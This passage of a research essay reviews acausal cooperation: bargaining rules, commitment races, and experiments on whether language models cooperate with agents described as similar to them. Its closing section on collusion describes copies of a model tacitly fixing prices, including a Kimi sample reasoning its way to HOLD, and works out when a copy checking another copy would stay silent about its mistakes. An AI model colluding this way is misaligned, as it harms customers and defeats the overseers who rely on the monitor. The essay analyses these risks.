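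Using different rules wastes little here. If Alice follows the Nash solution and Bob follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, she gets 11.13 and he gets 3.93. Even if each aims for their own best agreement, they get 11.25 and 3.82, still well above what they would get without trading. Each contribution is useful whatever the other agent does, whereas on the one-lane bridge two different rules can cause a crash.

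It is harder to explain why Alice should expect her choice to affect how likely Bob is to give her anything. Oesterheld imagines three players with different tastes who own different amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake. One player sends another a piece of the recipient's favourite flavour. Even if the players use identical decision procedures, this may not settle how much cake the sender should expect in return, because their situations differ.

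### Whether the agents would find the same rule

Armstrong's proposal fails in the example because it would leave Bob worse off than having no agreement, so he has no reason to follow it. Alice therefore has no reason to expect him to.

Treutlein thinks the Nash solution could be a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. The solution follows from a few plausible principles and is also the outcome of a model in which players take turns making offers. Searches of Google Scholar consistently found more than ten times as many papers on it as on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Treutlein concedes that Nash's fame and the earlier date of his solution may explain some of this difference. The economists who wrote these papers also learned from one another, so their agreement is weak evidence about what isolated civilisations would choose.

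Agents that chose the Nash solution would still need to use the same disagreement point. One candidate is the outcome when everyone serves their own values. Another is the outcome of threats each player makes to improve its bargaining position. In one of Treutlein's examples, the Nash solution based on threats gives a player 2.5, less than the 3 that player would get in the game's ordinary Nash equilibrium.

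Groups of players may also prefer to leave a general agreement. In a three-player example, the Nash solution gives two players 4.33 each and the third 5.67, but the first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. In another example, the players get 5, 5 and 15 if each serves its own values. The first two can get 8 each by cooperating with each other, but this leaves the third with 5. No agreement can both keep the first two from leaving and give the third the 15 it would get without cooperation.

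Oesterheld suggests instead that everyone maximize the same weighted sum of all the agents' utilities. Treutlein proves that if agents use different weights, they generally miss some possible gains. But utilities have no natural common unit, so the agents also need a shared way to scale them. If they scale each utility to run from 0 to 1 and weight them equally, a millionaire might have to devote half her fortune to a beggar's goals and get little in return. Oesterheld finds scaling by variance more promising, but Treutlein gives a case where it requires one player to give up 1 unit of utility so that another, who can do nothing in return, gains 3.

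### Choosing without looking

Abram Demski sets out the general problem in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. An updateless agent chooses its policy before taking account of what it will observe. Demski compares two such agents to people who write their decisions on slips of paper without looking at each other's. Most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium assume they learn from repeated play, real or imagined. But repetition also creates many new equilibria, some of them very bad. Updateless agents are at a further disadvantage because they ignore information about which equilibrium they are in.

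Demski objects to the idea of making the choice of agreement fairer by having agents choose from behind a veil of ignorance, as if they didn't yet know their own position. The objection is that each agent would have to construct its own veil, and ignorant agents have no reason to construct the same one.

Another of Oesterheld's cake examples shows how much this can matter. One agent prefers strawberry cake and the other vanilla, and each values a portion of its favourite flavour at 2 and of the other at 1. A machine will produce only one flavour, and each agent can either take a portion or send the other a portion that is 20% larger. Before they know the flavour, their best plan is to give all the cake to whoever prefers that flavour. This is worth 2.2 to each on average, compared with 1.8 if both always send their portions and 1.5 if both keep them. Once they learn that the flavour is vanilla,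 the strawberry lover can expect nothing from this plan. An agent that chooses as if it didn't know the flavour may therefore follow a different agreement from one that takes the flavour into account.

Demski suggests that agents could learn what to be updateless about instead of starting from a fixed prior. This might make their veils of ignorance more likely to match, though Demski is unsure whether it would help.

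### Commitment races

An agent can try to settle the choice of agreement by committing first. If one driver in a game of Chicken visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other should swerve. But if both throw out their wheels before noticing what the other has done, they crash. Daniel Kokotajlo described the general problem in 2019 in *The Commitment Races problem*. An agent that learns of another's commitment has to adapt to it, so each agent has a reason to commit before thinking much about the other. Which agent counts as first depends on what each has worked out about the other when it commits, rather than on clock time, so even isolated agents can race to commit.

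Suppose a driver thinks the other will commit without looking with probability r, and will otherwise wait and swerve. In Clifton's version of the game, committing is worth 1 − 11r and waiting to see is worth −r, so committing is better if r is below 1/10.

This assumes that the driver's choice is no evidence of what the other will choose. Against an exact copy, an evidential decision theorist would expect −10 from committing and 0 from waiting, so it would wait. So similarity can prevent a race, but only if the agents are also similar in how they decide whether to commit.

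Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet, their commitments force them into war. For Alice and Bob, these solutions differ by less than 0.2 units of spending each, so the disagreement does little harm unless they punish each other for it.

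Greater transparency may reduce or increase the risk of clashing commitments. Clifton notes that countries that monitor each other are less likely to make dangerous commitments at the same time. But commitments are more tempting when others can see them, because a commitment that nobody notices has little effect on what others do. A waiting period before commitments become binding would let agents withdraw from a clash, but only if they were in contact.

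*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed that an agent could avoid another agent's influence by making its own commitment before simulating that agent. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the method might stop a small conflict between commitments from escalating.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach is to limit the damage from agents' possible failure to coordinate. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains that whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or take $5 each depends on how they would play Chicken. Sometimes, though, one can show that a new game would turn out better for both without knowing which equilibrium they would reach. The new game is then a safe Pareto improvement.

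Clifton's example of a simulated war shows how a change to a game can help both sides. Two countries dispute a territory worth 10 to each. One would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce each country's payoff by 3, so their expected payoffs are 3 and 1. If they instead use a trusted simulation to decide the winner with the same odds, their expected payoffs are 6 and 4.

Such a change is safe only if it doesn't alter the agents' behaviour for the worse. Suppose a device in Clifton's version of Chicken changes each driver's payoff from a crash from −10 to −2. Neither driver can lose from this if both drive as before, but they may take more risks. In the original game's randomising equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time and has an expected payoff of −0.1. In the equivalent equilibrium with the device, each swerves only half the time and has an expected payoff of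 −0.5.

Designers could rule out such changes in behaviour by having the agents play as if a crash still meant a loss of 10. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formalises a similar assumption, that players reach corresponding outcomes in any two games with the same structure and no strictly dominated actions.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to programs that read each other's code. Each program has a default strategy, but if the defaults would lead to an inefficient outcome, the programs "renegotiate" to one that is better for both. They still have to agree on which better outcome to choose. In Chicken, for example, both drivers prefer any other outcome to a crash but disagree about who should swerve. If the agents are isolated, neither can check that the other is willing to renegotiate.

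### Uncertainty about partners

Even agents that have settled on a rule gain less if they doubt that partners with different values exist. Treutlein calculates the gain for two types with equal resources that follow the Nash solution in a very large population. The result depends on how quickly returns diminish as an agent spends more on one type's values:

| Probability that another agent has the other type's values | Gain if value grows with the square root of spending | Gain if value grows with the logarithm of spending (a billion units each) |
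|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 9% |

With square-root returns, halving the probability from 0.5 to 0.25 removes most of the gain. Armstrong called this a "double decrease" because the gain falls roughly with the square of the probability. With logarithmic returns, the first units spent on neglected values do so much good that trade is still worthwhile even when partners are fairly rare.

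The strength of the link matters in a similar way. In the running example, each cooperator takes 1 from its own type's values and adds 2 to the other's. Let d be the amount by which an agent's cooperation raises the probability that each agent of the other type cooperates, and let s be the same amount for each agent of its own type. If the types are equally common and the population is very large, the agent's values gain 2d for every s they lose, so cooperation is better when 2d is greater than s, or when d/s exceeds 1/2.

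The links can therefore be weak, as long as the link to agents with different values (d) is more than half as strong as the link to agents with the same values (s). Oesterheld is optimistic that this condition holds because agents with the same decision theory can have almost any values. But agents that share values may also share a history and ways of thinking, which would make s larger than d. If only a quarter of the other agents have different values, d would have to be more than 1.5 times s, so cooperation wouldn't be worthwhile even if the agent's links to all the others were equally strong.

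## What language models do when told they face a similar agent

Many people now let agents built on large language models negotiate and trade for them, and the two sides of a deal may well use the same model. Kundu and colleagues tested whether such agents cooperate when told they are alike. They gave nine models the running example with its usual payoffs, told each to maximize its own points, and asked for a probability for each action. They also told each model that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, and that the other agent knew this. They raised the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and collected ten answers at each step.

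When the prompt left out similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o, by far the oldest of the nine, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every similarity score. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation rate fell back to zero as the score rose further.

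Several of these are small, cheap versions of their developers' models, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest models would do. The estimates are also rough, since a rate of 70% measured from ten answers has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

### Payoffs and stated reasons

In a similarity equilibrium, where a similar agent joins a deviation with a known probability, the switch to cooperation comes at 50%. Gemini switched at exactly that point when its reasoning effort was set to high, and more gradually when it reasoned less. The models also responded to the payoffs roughly as the theory predicts. The predicted threshold was 20% when mutual cooperation paid 5 and a lone defector got 6, and 10% when the payoffs were 10 and 11. In these games, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the similarity score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. Multiplying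 every payoff by 3 or 10 doesn't change the predicted threshold, and it didn't clearly change the models' behavior either.

A general disposition to be kind would not produce this pattern, since the same models defect when they are told nothing about similarity. Their written reasoning also suggests that kindness is not the cause. Kundu and colleagues had another model check it for 17 kinds of justification. The agent's own payoff was important at every score, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers. This text is imperfect evidence, because the reasons a model gives may differ from the ones that drive its choice, as the blogger jacktlab cautions in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*.

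The models interpreted the percentage differently. In one answer at 60%, Gemma treated it as the probability that the other agent would reach the same conclusion, and assumed that the agent would otherwise defect. This makes cooperation worth 1.2 and defection 1. At 80%, Claude treated the percentage as the probability that the two actions would match, which makes cooperation worth 1.6 and defection 1.4. Under Claude's interpretation, cooperation is worth more than defection only above 75%, which could explain why Claude cooperated most at 80%.

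At a similarity score of 100%, Claude reasoned quite differently. It argued that both players will defect because they reason identically and defection is dominant for both. This is Binmore's reply to the symmetry argument, and GPT-5.4 mini gave much the same reply at the same score. Perfect similarity therefore doesn't settle whether to cooperate, for language models or for philosophers. The model must still decide whether to treat the shared conclusion as something it can choose or as already fixed by dominance.

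### Other games

Kundu and colleagues also tried four other games. In one, a public goods game with three players, each contributed unit returned half a unit to every player. Gemini still contributed at high rates once the similarity score reached 60%, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped contributing. The researchers note that at 50% similarity, the chance that both other players contribute is only 25%. But a player's payoff depends on the expected number of contributors, and the threshold in their own theory is 1/2, as in the running example. So the extra player seems to have confused the models or made them more cautious than the payoffs warrant.

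In the stag hunt, most models hunted stag when they had no information about similarity, but were less willing to when given a low similarity score. Claude hunted stag less often at every score below 80% than when it had no score. In a similarity equilibrium, a low score is no reason to stop hunting stag, because a partner that was going to hunt stag will still do so. The models apparently used the score to predict whether the partner would make the same choice as they did.

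In the game of Chicken, most models swerved 90% of the time when given no similarity score, as in the game's randomising equilibrium. Almost any score made most of them swerve more often. But Gemma never swerved when the score was 0%, reasoning that a completely different driver would do the opposite. Two copies of Gemma that both received this score would crash and get −10 each.

In the traveler's dilemma, the pricing game between two sellers, Gemini and DeepSeek behaved much as they had in the prisoner's dilemma, except that DeepSeek mostly defected when the score was 100%. Gemma cooperated only when the score was 100%, and then about 60% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini's answers again didn't depend on the score, but it chose the lowest price in only 50–70% of them. It seemed to aim more at slightly undercutting its rival than at the equilibrium price.

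### Scores with nothing behind them

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it helps predict how the partner will choose. To see whether the models checked this, Kundu and colleagues told them which of ten tests the score came from. Seven were real benchmarks, on subjects from moral dilemmas and expert knowledge to career interests, such as how much one would like to drive a bus. An eighth measured how the agents responded to similarity scores in the prisoner's dilemma. The last two were controls in which an outside process tossed coins or rolled dice and assigned the results to each agent.

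The source of the score made little difference to whether the models cooperated, even though the prompt told them to think hard about the benchmark's relevance. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score came from matching coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised the random controls as noise, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. People may make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which strangers were more helpful to someone who shared their birthday.

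The prompt's wording also affected cooperation. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated after being told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When the prompt described the same numbers as degrees of difference, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude never did, while Gemini's behavior hardly changed. But when the prompt attributed the score to a benchmark, Claude's cooperation rose steadily with the score and stayed high at every score above 60%. Claude's odd peak at 80% therefore seems specific to one prompt.

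These results weaken the case that the models were estimating a conditional difference. The models did sensible arithmetic with almost any number they had, but they rarely questioned the number itself. Some may also have guessed what the experimenters wanted, because the prompt called similarity a "twist", and a twist in a puzzle usually matters.

Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), whose work Kundu and colleagues summarise, told agents whether the other player would reach the same conclusion, rather than giving them a percentage. Cooperation depended much more on this expectation of shared reasoning than on whether both agents ran the same model. Shared reasoning should matter more, because one model can reach different conclusions from different instructions. But the experimenters again supplied the belief, which a deployed agent would have to form from evidence.

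### Scores that the models compute themselves

Kundu and colleagues next replaced the invented percentages with measured ones for five models: Gemini, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemma. They used 150 questions from each of four benchmarks: Moral Choice, the personality test TRAIT, a set of problems like Newcomb's, and Humanity's Last Exam, which asks expert-level academic questions. They scored each pair's similarity in two ways. The first used a fixed formula, usually the share of identical answers. In the second, each model read the other's answers and reasoning and judged how similar they were, without seeing its own answers or knowing that it would later receive the score in a game.

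All the scores fell between 62% and 99% except the formula's score on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models often gave different answers. The models still judged themselves highly similar on that benchmark. Their judgements depended more on the judge than on the model being judged. Scores were lower when the judge saw only the other model's decisions, so the explanations seem to have made the models look more alike, perhaps because language models justify quite different choices in much the same style.

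The models then played each other with these scores in the prompt. If 0% stands for universal defection and 100% for universal cooperation, they achieved the following share of the possible gain:

| Source of the score | Score from formula | Score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Choice | 73% | 73% |
| TRAIT | 71% | 63% |
| Newcomb-like problems | 43% | 55% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2% | 62% |

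The bottom row compares the same five models, with the same underlying similarity, on the same questions. They cooperated almost never or more than half the time, depending on who computed the score.

The best formula scores recovered about 72% of the possible gain, but this doesn't mean that 72% of pairs cooperated with each other. In the running example, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so the average payoff is 1 plus the overall rate of cooperation, regardless of who cooperates. If Gemini cooperates with GPT-5.4 mini and GPT defects, they average 1.5, even though Gemini gets 0 and GPT gets 3. If GPT always defected, as it did in the earlier tests, the other four models could raise the recovered gain to 80% at most, and part of that gain would go to GPT. A high similarity score between unlike agents can therefore raise the average payoff even when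 one agent exploits the other.

### Cooperation without a score

Language models don't cooperate by default when a game is played only once. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six modern models defected throughout in four social dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning. The researchers then changed the games in ways that give even a causal decision theorist a reason to cooperate. Binding contracts and a trusted mediator worked best. Repetition worked much less well when partners changed between rounds. In a simulated population where models with higher payoffs became more common, cooperation increased under all these arrangements. The best similarity scores computed by formula would rank just behind contracts, though this comparison is rough because the study of those scores used different models.

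The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites Li and Shirado's finding that models trained for stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas. This is compatible with the finding that Gemini switched to cooperation more cleanly at 50% when it reasoned more. In both cases reasoning seems to make the model follow the payoffs more closely, and the payoffs favour defection when the prompt gives no sign that the players' choices are linked.

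Meulemans and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents built on foundation models settled into cooperation without receiving a similarity score. According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents saw either their complete history with each other or records of how both had played against the same outside opponents, so they could judge for themselves how alike they were. The agents also planned their moves instead of just answering a question about what to do. If the planner rates each action by what the model predicts will follow it, evidential decision theory (EDT) is already built into the planner. Cooperation would then show that the model's predictions about itself and its partner are linked, but not that the model itself favours EDT.

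Shared history also allows ordinary reciprocity. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that infer what kind of partner they have from the play so far. It builds on earlier work in which agents cooperate because each tries to influence how the other learns, which is a causal influence. Using records of play against outside opponents rules out retaliation between the two agents, but a model might still reward a partner for a good record with others.

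Matching defections would make a better test. In the earlier example of agents that might be copies, a run of matching defections led both to cooperate, whereas it would have made an agent guided by reciprocity or reputation less willing to do so. If a language model cooperated more with a partner that had defected in exactly the same situations as the model, its behavior would be hard to explain without an inference from similarity.

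Agents could also inspect each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested whether models could predict how more than 230 human-written programs would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and found that the models can understand strategic code. But when one agent reads another's program before the game, the program creates a causal link between them. Few agents would also learn much about a language model's decisions by reading its weights.

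### What models think of the decision theories

Oesterheld and colleagues wrote a set of questions to test language models on Newcomb's problem and similar problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the current version, DTBench, has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes. One attitude question asks what an agent should do in a prisoner's dilemma against its exact copy when the copy can't observe the agent's move. Anthropic (2026) includes the questions with correct answers in an index of conceptual reasoning but leaves out the attitude questions.

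*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026) reports that in the original study, models that scored better on decision theory and on general tests of ability were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. Kundu and colleagues quote its finding that more capable models tended to have attitudes "more favorable to EDT".

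That label covers more than EDT, because EDT and functional decision theory (FDT) give the same answer on most of the questions. The score therefore mainly measures disagreement with causal decision theory (CDT). Emery Cooper, who checked the benchmark's questions, reviewed the cases where Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. In 13 of them EDT and FDT give the same answer, and only a few distinguish EDT from related theories. Another 16 partly non-EDT responses came from questions that Cooper considers confounded. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* gives an example in which an AI assistant notices that a program will make an agent behave more like a causal decision theorist. Opus said that the assistant needn't warn the programmer. This counts as the CDT answer, but an evidential decision theorist could easily agree with it.

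An FDT agent, unlike an EDT agent, needs to believe that a shared decision procedure produced the matching answers before it treats a similarity score as a reason to cooperate. Newer models appear to favour FDT when asked directly. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as the correct theory 100 times out of 100. An agent that actually followed FDT should ignore matching coin tosses and be fairly suspicious of matching personality tests.

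A model's opinion about decision theory may not predict how it plays a game. jacktlab's pilot tests suggested that models cooperate with a twin less readily than they take one box in Newcomb's problem, although the two problems have nearly the same structure. This could be sensible if the twin might choose differently. Cooperating in the running example requires a 75% chance that the two choices match, while taking one box in Lewis's version of Newcomb's problem requires barely more than a 50% chance that the prediction is right. An exact twin's choice is almost certain to match, well above either threshold. If models were still less willing to cooperate in that case, it would suggest that they have learned the popular answer to Newcomb's problem without applying its reasoning elsewhere.

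The models' training text contains that reasoning. In a sample printed in the Kimi post, Kimi K2.6 names Hofstadter and superrationality and remarks, "Many similar LLM prompt engineering puzzles are designed to elicit this cooperation". A model that cooperates because it recognises the puzzle may still be using its own choice as evidence about its copy, much as a student can correctly use a proof learned from a textbook. But the model's cooperation may then depend on the problem looking familiar.

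### Training copies against each other

The Kimi experiment shows how further training can change these attitudes. It trained Kimi K2.6 by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a high score. The model faced 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The payoffs were those in the running example minus 1. For each version, the model produced 16 answers at a time. Each answer's score was its average payoff against the other 15. Training then made the answer more or less likely depending on how far its score was above or below the group's average.

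Suppose that eight answers cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperator meets seven other cooperators among its 15 opponents and averages −0.07, while each defector meets eight cooperators and averages 1.07. Training compares these scores with the group's average of 0.5, so it makes defection more likely. If all 16 cooperated, each would get 1, but none would be above average, so training would reinforce nothing. This is the population test applied to lines of reasoning. Defecting answers spread because they do better against the existing mixture, although each answer gets 0 once all of them defect.

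After 70 steps of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The original model never said yes in 20 attempts when asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, while the trained model said yes 18 times. But the trained model's answer still depended heavily on the wording of the question. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it never said yes, and it tended to reason that the website was right to call cooperation rational.

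A commenter who generally prefers FDT thought that it too should probably recommend defection in this training. The training rewarded an answer only for how far it outscored its group, so when every answer in a group made the same choice, none came out ahead. This removed the benefit of mutual cooperation that acausal reasoning relies on. The post describes its set-up as very simplified and says developers are unlikely to train on twin dilemmas directly. It expects similar but weaker pressures in other training that involves several agents, though it has no good estimate of how strong they would be.

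Copies of a language model also choose less uniformly than copies of a deterministic program. Models usually pick each word with some randomness, so two copies with identical weights and prompts have the same probability of cooperating but may choose differently. If that probability is 70%, the copies match only 58% of the time. As in the earlier example with two possible universes, their choices are linked only while the agent is unsure what that probability is. The cooperation rates above show how often models act on a belief that their choices are linked, but they don't measure the link itself.

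### Collusion

The reasoning that lets two agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma can also harm people outside the game. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that awareness of similarity could help large numbers of AI agents coordinate with very little communication. Sellers could use the same ability to keep prices high, and if they did so without communicating, a regulator would have no messages to find. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties, and may also fail together, for instance in financial markets.

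The traveler's dilemma experiment comes close to a test of collusion, although it wasn't designed as one. In this version, two competing sellers cooperate by both charging 5 instead of 2, and buyers presumably pay the difference. Gemini moved towards this outcome when given a high similarity score. The standard prompt gave it only actions and points, so the result doesn't show whether it would do the same if it knew that customers would suffer or that the law forbade it.

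One prompt in the Kimi experiment cast two copies as vendors who must simultaneously choose HOLD or SLASH, apparently referring to their prices. In a sample from the first step of training, Kimi first notes that SLASH is the dominant action. It then reasons that the other vendor will reach the same conclusion it does, decides that it is in effect choosing for both, and picks HOLD. This is only one answer, but it contains the whole argument for tacit price-fixing between copies, and nobody had suggested collusion to the model. Training a model towards CDT would make this argument less persuasive to it, but would also make it less cooperative where cooperation is welcome.

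The same problem arises when a developer uses one copy of a model to check another's work. Each copy can report the other's mistakes or stay silent. Silence is worth 2 to the other copy, and reporting earns a reward of g. Let a be the probability that the other copy stays silent if the first does, and b the probability that it stays silent if the first reports. The expected value to the first copy is then 2a for silence and 2b + g for reporting. Two causal decision theorists will report for any reward above zero. Agents that treat their choices as linked will stay silent whenever a − b exceeds g/2. For exact copies, a is 1 and b is 0, so they will report only if the reward is more than 2. An overseer who assumes that the agents reason causally could therefore set the reward too low.

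Overseers might instead try to weaken the agents' belief that they are alike. The experiments suggest this would be unreliable, since hiding the score didn't stop Gemini, Grok or Qwen from cooperating, and describing the agents in terms of their differences had little effect on Gemini. Outsiders can also exploit the belief. An agent that always defects would get a payoff of 3 against Gemini by presenting a false certificate of similarity, and Gemini's response to coin tosses suggests that the certificate wouldn't need to be very convincing.
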